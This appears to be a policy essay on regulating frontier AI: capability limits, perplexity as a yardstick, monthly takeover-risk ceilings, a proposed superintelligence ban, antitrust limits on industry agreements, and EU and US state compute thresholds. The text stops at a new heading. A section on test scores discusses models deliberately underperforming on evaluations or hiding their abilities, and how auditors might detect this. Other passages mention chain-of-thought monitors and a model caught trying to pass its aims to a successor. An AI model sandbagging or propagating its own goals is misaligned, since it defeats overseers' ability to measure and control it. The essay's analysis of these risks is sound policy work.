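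The rule would apply to a whole family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because the comparison is with that earlier model, a company could not avoid the rule by making many small improvements and calling each one insignificant. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a newly corrected model could counter a harmful one already causing damage.

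Developers could continue training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking this because companies would then submit fewer versions for testing, and new methods would accumulate unused. But a company might exploit this permission by training the model on real research problems and keeping the solutions. The broader ban would be easier to audit, but it would also stop engineers from using the new model for harmless work, including routine security repairs that didn't qualify as an emergency.

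## Limits on capability and on risk

Under a waiting period or a compute share rule, a company can still reach any level of capability if it takes long enough. A capability threshold would stop it at a measured level until it met the conditions for going further. Unlike a compute ceiling, this limit would not become weaker as methods improved. But somebody would have to measure how capable a model is and judge what would make it safe enough.

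### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

OpenAI called for limits on AI capability on 30 November 2026, in a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Their first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their second principle is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

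OpenAI gives no number for the first limit and no date. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also doesn't name anyone to check compliance or any penalty for a company that breaks the rules. A limit "relative to people" is hard to turn into a number, since today's models far outperform people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. OpenAI argues that without common standards a cautious company loses ground, as OpenAI says it did when it paused training in September.

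Amodei published his own plan the same day. According to Diario TI, his fifth principle for a law would have a qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power, but he proposes no values for the thresholds either.

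The preference fits Amodei's view that the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, a compute cap is a poor tool because it stops careful and careless developers at the same size, while a threshold with a safety condition lets the careful ones continue. Such a threshold also avoids a general halt, which Amodei opposes partly because he wants AI's benefits and believes developers can build it safely.

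The two plans differ most over the role of government. Diario TI notes that OpenAI wants standards that companies agree on and gives the government no specific role. Amodei wants a binding law because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He would also let individual states demand more than the federal minimum.

Amodei's proposed agency would have wide discretion. Nobody has worked out how much monitoring must improve to "match" a given gain in hacking skill, so officials would decide case by case. Narrowing their powers would reduce the scope for abuse but might leave them unable to act in time. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, accuses Anthropic of having already tried to narrow such powers. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he objects that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft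 from October, would have let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects the company to keep opposing strong laws.

### What perplexity measures

A capability limit needs a scale. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A language model reads text in tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, give the standard definition, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

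$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, with an average of 1.07, and $e^{1.07}$ is about 2.9. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the average negative logarithm, 1.07 here, and calls it log-perplexity.

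Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as the source of a model's general intelligence. Later stages mostly draw out abilities the model already has. OpenAI has therefore tracked perplexity for years, and Pachocki published some of the scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

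| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot predict |

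(The third column assumes natural logarithms.) The differences look small because the measure averages over every token, including the many that any decent model predicts correctly.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete achievement that would let them go past it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He wants this done soon because AI might discover many better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, much as it recently did with results in mathematics. He doubts that safety research would speed up enough to keep pace.

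For a regulator, perplexity has two advantages over counting operations. First, it falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus commented that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (collected by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Second, developers can track perplexity during a training run, so a company could stop at the limit instead of discovering afterwards that it had passed it.

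### Where perplexity misleads

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens. For example, two models might predict a 400-byte passage equally well, each with negative natural log-probabilities that total 80. If the first model's *tokenizer*, the program that cuts up the text, produces 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the second model's tokenizer produces 80 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, and both models score 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte for that reason.

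The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, which other companies normally cannot see. Microsoft got permission to use it, and its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison works because Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokenizer. A law would need a test set that no developer had trained on, and a neutral body would have to keep it secret. Pachocki concedes the difficulty but believes companies can find comparable measures if they commit to transparency.

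He also concedes that perplexity misses gains after pretraining. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model far more capable but does not improve its perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Within that period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level would probably have missed most of the progress of those years. It could also steer developers towards training that it does not cover.

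*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains another weakness, which is that perplexity depends on how well calibrated a model's confidence is as well as on how often the model is right. Suppose one model gives nine out of ten correct tokens a probability of 0.9 and the tenth only 0.0001. Its log-perplexity is 1.02. A second model gives eight correct tokens a probability of 0.7 and the other two 0.3, ranking a wrong token higher both times. It makes twice as many mistakes, but its log-perplexity is much better (lower), at 0.53.

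Finally, some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so there is a floor below which a model's score cannot fall, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the error that a model can still eliminate. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove only 13%. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller and smaller improvements in the score will bring larger and larger gains in intelligence. If so, equal improvements in the score would not add equal amounts of risk.

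No theory connects a perplexity score to a particular ability, either. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, so a first limit at 0.70, for example, would be a guess about where the next dangerous ability will appear. Perplexity seems useful as an early warning and as a check on whether pretraining is accelerating, but too narrow to be the only trigger for a legal limit.

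### Test scores and deliberate failure

The AI Futures Project would measure capability with something like Epoch's index. The index uses benchmark results from finished models, so it captures gains from reasoning and later training. It also works across companies without access to their code or tokenizers. The group would focus on risky abilities, especially automated AI research, and add private benchmarks so that companies cannot train for the test. One of the group's options is a rule that no model above a certain score on the index may assist AI research. The group thinks that if only the United States applied the rule, a fixed limit would have to be fairly high.

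A test score can understate what a model can do. A company close to a threshold has a reason to train its model to fail certain questions, and a model that recognises a test might underperform even if nobody intended it to. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. The AI Futures Project proposes briefly retraining a model to see whether its score jumps, and having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Those records would help to catch a dishonest company, but they would help much less if the model had learned to hide its abilities without anyone intending it.

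The simplest way to cheat on perplexity would be to hand over an earlier version of the model, and auditors could prevent this by checking that the version they score is the one the company uses. They could then compare perplexity with test scores, and should look for hidden abilities if a model's perplexity has improved a great deal but its test scores have not.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

Capability is only a stand-in for danger, since a strong model behind good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. The regime that the AI Futures Project considers ideal would limit danger directly. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them employee-level access at each frontier developer. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's operations over some coming period will lead to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would average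 the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a ceiling. The limit has to rest on forecasts because nobody could correct a takeover afterwards.

The group's example is a ceiling of about 1% a month for each company. The group assumes a 75% chance of takeover during the 18-month full-speed path from Automated Coder that Gan borrowed for his model. It thinks that with the ceiling, the United States could reduce that chance to around 40% and still stay ahead of China.

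If $k$ companies each run an independent monthly risk $r$, the chance of at least one disaster within $n$ months is

$$R = 1 - (1 - r)^{kn}$$

With three companies at 1% a month each, $R$ reaches 40% when $n = \ln 0.6 / (3 \ln 0.99)$, which is 16.9 months. The group's calculation is therefore right for a period of about 17 months. Adding 3% a month would give 40% after 13 months, but that counts disasters in months after an earlier disaster. At full speed, a 75% total over 18 months corresponds to 2.5% a month for each company, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by 60%.

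However, 17 months is slightly less than the full-speed period, and a ceiling that made companies more careful would presumably make the period longer.

| Actual monthly risk per company | Total after 12 months | Total after 17 months | Total after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 23% | 36% |
| 1% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 2% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

If the ceiling added a year, making 30 months in all, three companies that stayed at exactly 1% a month would reach a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company's monthly average would have to be just under 0.6%. The group expects the risk to be lower in the early stages, so the maximum for the worst month could be above that average. A monthly ceiling does not limit total risk unless somebody also limits the number of months and the number of companies. With a fourth company at 1%, the total would reach 40% in under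 13 months.

Even 1% is a very high risk to permit. The group compares it with the American aviation standard, which allows a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate for each company, and the accident could end in human extinction. The group defends the 1% figure as what may be achievable if China does not slow down, and would change it as China's behaviour became clearer. Someone who puts the full-speed risk far below 75% will find the ceiling unnecessary, and someone who thinks no government may accept a 40% chance of takeover will want a ban.

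### What the assessors would have to judge

A risk ceiling is attractive because a company could meet it in many ways. It could slow down, switch to a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to oversee, pay for constant monitoring, or withdraw a model that staff caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. A rule based on a fixed share of compute rewards none of these measures. Under a risk ceiling, a company with strong evidence of safety could also go faster, then use the more capable models for safety research.

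All of this depends on the assessors' estimates, and there is little reason yet to trust them to within a factor of two. If the true risk were 2% when the assessors reported 1%, the total risk after 17 months would be 64% instead of 40%. METR's existing outside assessments contain no numerical estimates of this kind, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Assessors also cannot build up a track record, because the event they are predicting would happen at most once.

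They would even have to agree on what the event is. A late marker such as a billion deaths is unmistakable, but by then governments might have lost the power to respond. Earlier markers, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but are vaguer and harder to agree on.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticise Amodei's plan on similar grounds. They argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. According to Common Dreams, they fear "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as before with official approval. Their objection applies at least as strongly to a numerical risk ceiling.

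Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press them for high estimates for a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project admits that its ideal regime is more open to this abuse than a compute rule, since hardly anyone could prove that an estimate of 1.3% instead of 0.9% was dishonest. Using several assessors and fixing the weight of each one's estimate would help somewhat, if the government did not choose all of them. Under monthly estimates, a company also gets little credit for safety research that produces benefits years later, and the estimates may leave out harm done elsewhere, such as when a rival steals the model.

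For now, the estimates would be most useful without a binding ceiling. Assessors could publish them for a year or two, explain their disagreements and show whether the estimates change when safeguards really do. The group prefers to start with simpler rules and introduce risk ceilings last, which would allow for this.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to set a capability limit that would apply regardless of safeguards. Their summary of 3 September applies the limit to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

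Sanders and Casar had raised the threshold for superintelligence by 23 September, when they presented the bill itself. The press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* now defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Under the first wording, a prosecutor could have argued that some existing models already qualified.

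The bill would also forbid AI systems that show certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. These categories could cover many more systems than the ban on superintelligence. Almost any capable language model can write something deceptive, so the effect would depend on how officials interpreted "deceive".

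A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced model and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company could be forced to dissolve and lose its charter, which Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty. The bill would also stop advanced AI development until the department had rules in place and commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad.

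A permanent ban on superintelligence would decide how far AI may surpass people, a question OpenAI leaves to "society". Officials would not have to decide whether a safety argument for superintelligence was good enough, and only a new law could undo the ban. But they would still have to recognise superintelligence before a developer finished building it, using the same imperfect tests as any other capability limit. If Amodei is right that developers can make very capable AI safe, the ban would also permanently give up the benefits of that AI.

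Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, with President Trump opposed to sweeping oversight. Casar was still campaigning for it on 30 November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then must be reintroduced.

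### Whether rivals may agree on limits

Without a statute, developers would have to agree on limits among themselves, and American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A company that loses a private lawsuit pays three times the damage it caused.

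If competing developers promised each other not to train any model below a certain perplexity, they would be agreeing not to improve their main product. Safety is a weak antitrust defence for such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that a defendant cannot justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

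A closer parallel is the Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit against the largest American car makers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled and accepted a court order against such agreements. They had allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying one that might endanger it. A court might well consider that difference important, but developers could not count on it.

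Other forms of cooperation are much safer. Companies can usually develop common tests through an open process, publish their own scores and ask Congress together for a binding law. Each can also decide on its own to stop at a threshold. The danger grows when one company's restraint depends on a private understanding that others will hold back too.

Political encouragement does not remove the legal risk. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. But the accord has no legal force, and in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials gives no immunity. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to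 sue over a plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. The Defense Production Act provides a defence for companies that follow certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the government for national defence, but it is doubtful that this could cover an agreement to slow development.

Rivals can therefore probably agree on how to measure capability, but an agreement on where to stop would be legally dangerous. Congress could remove the danger with a narrow exemption, under which officials approve the terms and make sure companies do not also coordinate prices or divide up customers. It could also impose the limit itself, and the companies would then need no agreement.

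## Laws whose duties begin at a set size

The main laws on frontier AI, in the European Union and three American states, impose obligations that begin once a developer or its models pass a set size. These laws don't cap how capable a model can be, so they restrict developers much less than the limits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Senator Sanders have proposed.

### The European threshold

The EU AI Act imposes duties in two steps. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider has to document it and summarise its training data. Heavier duties begin when a model poses "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, officials presume that a model is powerful enough to pose this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total.

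The provider of an AI model with systemic risks must evaluate it, test it with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

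A model that meets the EU's threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model the same way if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

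### Three American states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later adopted nearly the same definitions. In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and whoever trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws apply to any developer with users in these states, which in effect includes every major developer in the world.

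AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets basic duties for every frontier developer. Developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

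A large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a summary of how it has assessed the risks of using its models internally, including models it has not released.

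New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original version covered only models that used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and cost more than \$100 million in compute. Legislators dropped the cost test, so a run above the FLOP threshold now counts whatever it cost.

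The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts. Unlike an application for a safety licence, it does not have to show that the model is safe.

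The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
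| Disclosure statement by large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the first audit in 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, including its own framework, so a company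 with a weak framework could pass.

### Why these duties do not limit growth

A developer that has met all these requirements may make its next training run a thousand times larger. Its duties would not become heavier, because none of the state laws has another tier above $10^{26}$ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The fines don't grow with the company either. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just reached the upper tier and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

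All three states also reserve the main fines for large developers. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could therefore train one of the world's biggest models, neglect its basic duties and owe no civil penalty under these provisions, although whistleblowers could still sue it.

The laws could slow a company indirectly. They require a large developer to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise to stop at some level of capability becomes enforceable. But the company can rewrite the promise as long as it publishes its reasons. The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power concerns access to the European market, so a company could keep training elsewhere.

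### How many models pass a fixed threshold

Kumar and Manning based their forecast on the total supply of computing power. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of two estimates. The first estimate, 3.4x, is based on chip production and spending. They give it three times as much weight as the second, 6.3x, which extends the historical growth of training compute.

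Kumar and Manning set aside compute for inference and experiments, then divide the rest among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take roughly 90% of training compute, and the largest run alone takes between 5% and 50%. A simulation draws models of each size at random until the compute runs out, and Kumar and Manning repeated it 1,000 times.

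| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9 to 56 |

The table shows the median number of models above each threshold released by each date. The American states set their threshold ten times as high as the European one, but this delays the rise in the number of models above it by only about two years.

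The forecast has held up fairly well so far. It gives 23 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. Kumar and Manning did not use data from that year to fit the model. By April 2025 Epoch AI's count had reached 30, including six from the previous two months. At that pace it would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median but within its interval of 32 to 64. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to cross the European threshold in the coming months, which is also consistent with the forecast.

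The forecast may be too high for the largest models. Its median is two models above $10^{27}$ FLOP by the end of 2026, whereas Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, used half that much compute. But the forecast's interval includes zero, and developers often keep secret how much compute they use.

The number of models that carry legal duties will differ from these counts. The data include models available only in China and some image and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose. But the database misses obscure models, and a company that modifies someone else's model may acquire duties too.

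Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models above the thresholds could overwhelm regulators and burden more companies. The problem is greater in Europe, where the law classifies each model separately. In the American states, a company with ten frontier models still writes one framework and, in Illinois, pays for one audit a year. The revenue test also spares smaller companies most of the work.

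### Fixed, scheduled and pegged thresholds

A legislature could let the threshold rise on a schedule, or peg it to the largest training run to date. Suppose that the largest run today is Grok 4's, at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A fixed threshold stays at $10^{26}$. A scheduled one starts there and rises 5x a year, and a pegged one is always a tenth of the largest run. After three years they would stand as follows:

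| Growth of the largest run | Largest run | Fixed threshold | Scheduled threshold | Pegged threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | $6.3 \times 10^{28}$ | $10^{26}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 2x a year | $4 \times 10^{27}$ | $10^{26}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ | $4 \times 10^{26}$ |

If training compute grows quickly, the fixed threshold covers developers whose runs are hundreds of times smaller than the leader's, while the scheduled threshold covers only those whose runs are at least a fifth the size of the leader's. If growth is slow, the scheduled threshold rises above every developer's runs, and no developer has any duties. This is a real risk, since Ho found little growth in training compute over the year to February 2026.

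A threshold pegged to the largest training run adjusts automatically as that run grows. The median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. This fits the historical record reasonably well, since the number ranged from 7 to 19 a year between 2020 and 2023. But the count is less stable when the largest run stops growing and other developers catch up. The simulation gives 31 such models for 2024, when the largest run in the data was no bigger than the previous year's.

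The greater drawback is that pegging exempts models more powerful than any that exist now. In the fast-growth example, a developer could use $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP after three years and stay below the threshold. If methods had meanwhile improved 3x a year, its model would have more than 300 times the effective compute of Grok 4. One company could also release all its rivals from their duties by training a model ten times larger than theirs, even though their models had not changed.

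Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed threshold and one pegged to the frontier depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its closeness to the frontier. A pegged threshold suits unknown dangers, which will probably appear first in the largest models. It works poorly for known dangers, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when other companies build better models. California's legislators anticipated this problem in SB 53, where they wrote that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

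Pegging also makes it hard for a developer to know its duties in advance, because a rival may be training a larger model in secret. Kumar and Manning describe one solution, which is to measure the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period and apply that figure to every training run in the period. Regulators would still need reliable reports of how much compute each company had used.

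### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and *Recital 111* of the Act describes the number as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted over time.

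The European Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change. The official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at $10^{25}$ floating-point operations of training compute, and Grok 4 used 50 times as much.

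Part of the difficulty is that there are good reasons both to lower the threshold as methods improve and to raise it as training runs grow.

The threshold dates from 2023. If methods improved 3x a year over the next three years, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to keep covering models of the same capability. If training compute grew 5x a year over the same period, the Commission would have to raise it to $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP to keep it at the same distance from the frontier. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so officials have to decide which models the threshold is meant to cover before they can update it sensibly.

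The American states can change their thresholds only by passing new legislation. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. New York's regulator must report every year from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029, including any changes to the law they recommend. Requiring legislation strengthens democratic control, but the thresholds could stay the same for years and could come to differ between the three states.

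### What training compute leaves out

A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses when it runs. A developer could train a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, just below the American threshold, and let it work a hundred times longer on each problem. The model would become more capable, but its training compute would not change. This objection has become more serious since 2024 because much of the recent progress has come from reasoning models.

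The gap matters less at the frontier, because a large developer with one model above the threshold already has to assess the dangers of using that model, including inside the company. The gap mainly helps developers who keep every training run below the threshold. The European Commission could still classify one of their models by its capabilities, but it would first have to notice that the model was dangerous.

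Distillation, or training a small model on the output of a large one, causes a similar problem. A small model trained with only $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP might inherit much of the ability of one trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$. The Commission's guidelines add the original model's compute to the small model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), which would put the small model far above the European threshold. But a company that distills a rival's model rarely knows how much compute the rival used.

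The American definitions include later changes that a developer makes to an existing model, such as fine-tuning, which is further training for particular uses. They do not mention distillation, which is training a new model on an old one's answers, and the new model does not clearly count as a changed version of the old one. In California and New York, a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a start-up that slightly adapts someone else's open model should not count as a frontier developer.

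Even for a single model, the total depends on what one counts. A common approximation for the main training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens it reads. A model with 400 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens takes about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the American one.

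The compute used in later training is harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose the main training run takes $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the attempts take $2 \times 10^{25}$ and the adjustments take $10^{25}$. The total of $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ is above the American threshold. If the developer leaves out the attempts, on the grounds that the model is only running at that stage, the total falls to $9 \times 10^{25}$ and the law does not apply.

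The state laws count the computing used for reinforcement learning, which is most naturally read to include the model's attempts at tasks. They don't specify whether to count failed runs, preliminary experiments or the computing another model used to write the training data. More detailed accounting rules could settle these questions, ideally with a standard log that an auditor can check. Such rules would make it harder for developers to stay below the threshold by counting selectively, but they would not make training compute a better measure of danger.

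### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate a developer as a company once a measure such as its yearly spending on AI research and development passed a set level. The duties would cover everything that affects the risk, including security and the internal use of unreleased models, and would not depend on the size of any one training run.

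A threshold based on a company's spending avoids most disputes about counting. A company could not get below it by moving compute from training to reasoning or by splitting a project into several smaller runs. Companies already track their spending, and auditors know how to check accounts. Small companies would also be exempt, even if they adapted very large open models. The approach resembles banking supervision, in which the authorities watch the whole institution as well as individual loans.

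A spending trigger would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and doing so becomes easier as methods improve and models leak or spread. It could also catch a large company whose AI research is harmless, unless the law defined the relevant research carefully. A fixed dollar threshold would cover more developers over time, just as a fixed number of operations does, because the cost of training a frontier model has been rising 3.5x a year.

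The American laws already base their heavier duties partly on a company's revenue, but revenue is a poor substitute for research spending when investors pay for the research. The heavier duties apply only to companies with both high revenue and a training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP. A rich company that keeps every run slightly below that size has no duties under these laws, and a laboratory with an enormous model but few customers has only the basic ones. A legislature could close both gaps by applying the full duties to any company with either high research spending or one very large run.

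## Company policies that tie growth to safety tests

Unlike these laws, the policies that some AI companies adopted from 2023 required them to retest their models after each further step in growth. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of a frontier safety policy to METR's own work in 2023 and lists twelve developers that have since published one.

### Tests after every fourfold or sixfold increase

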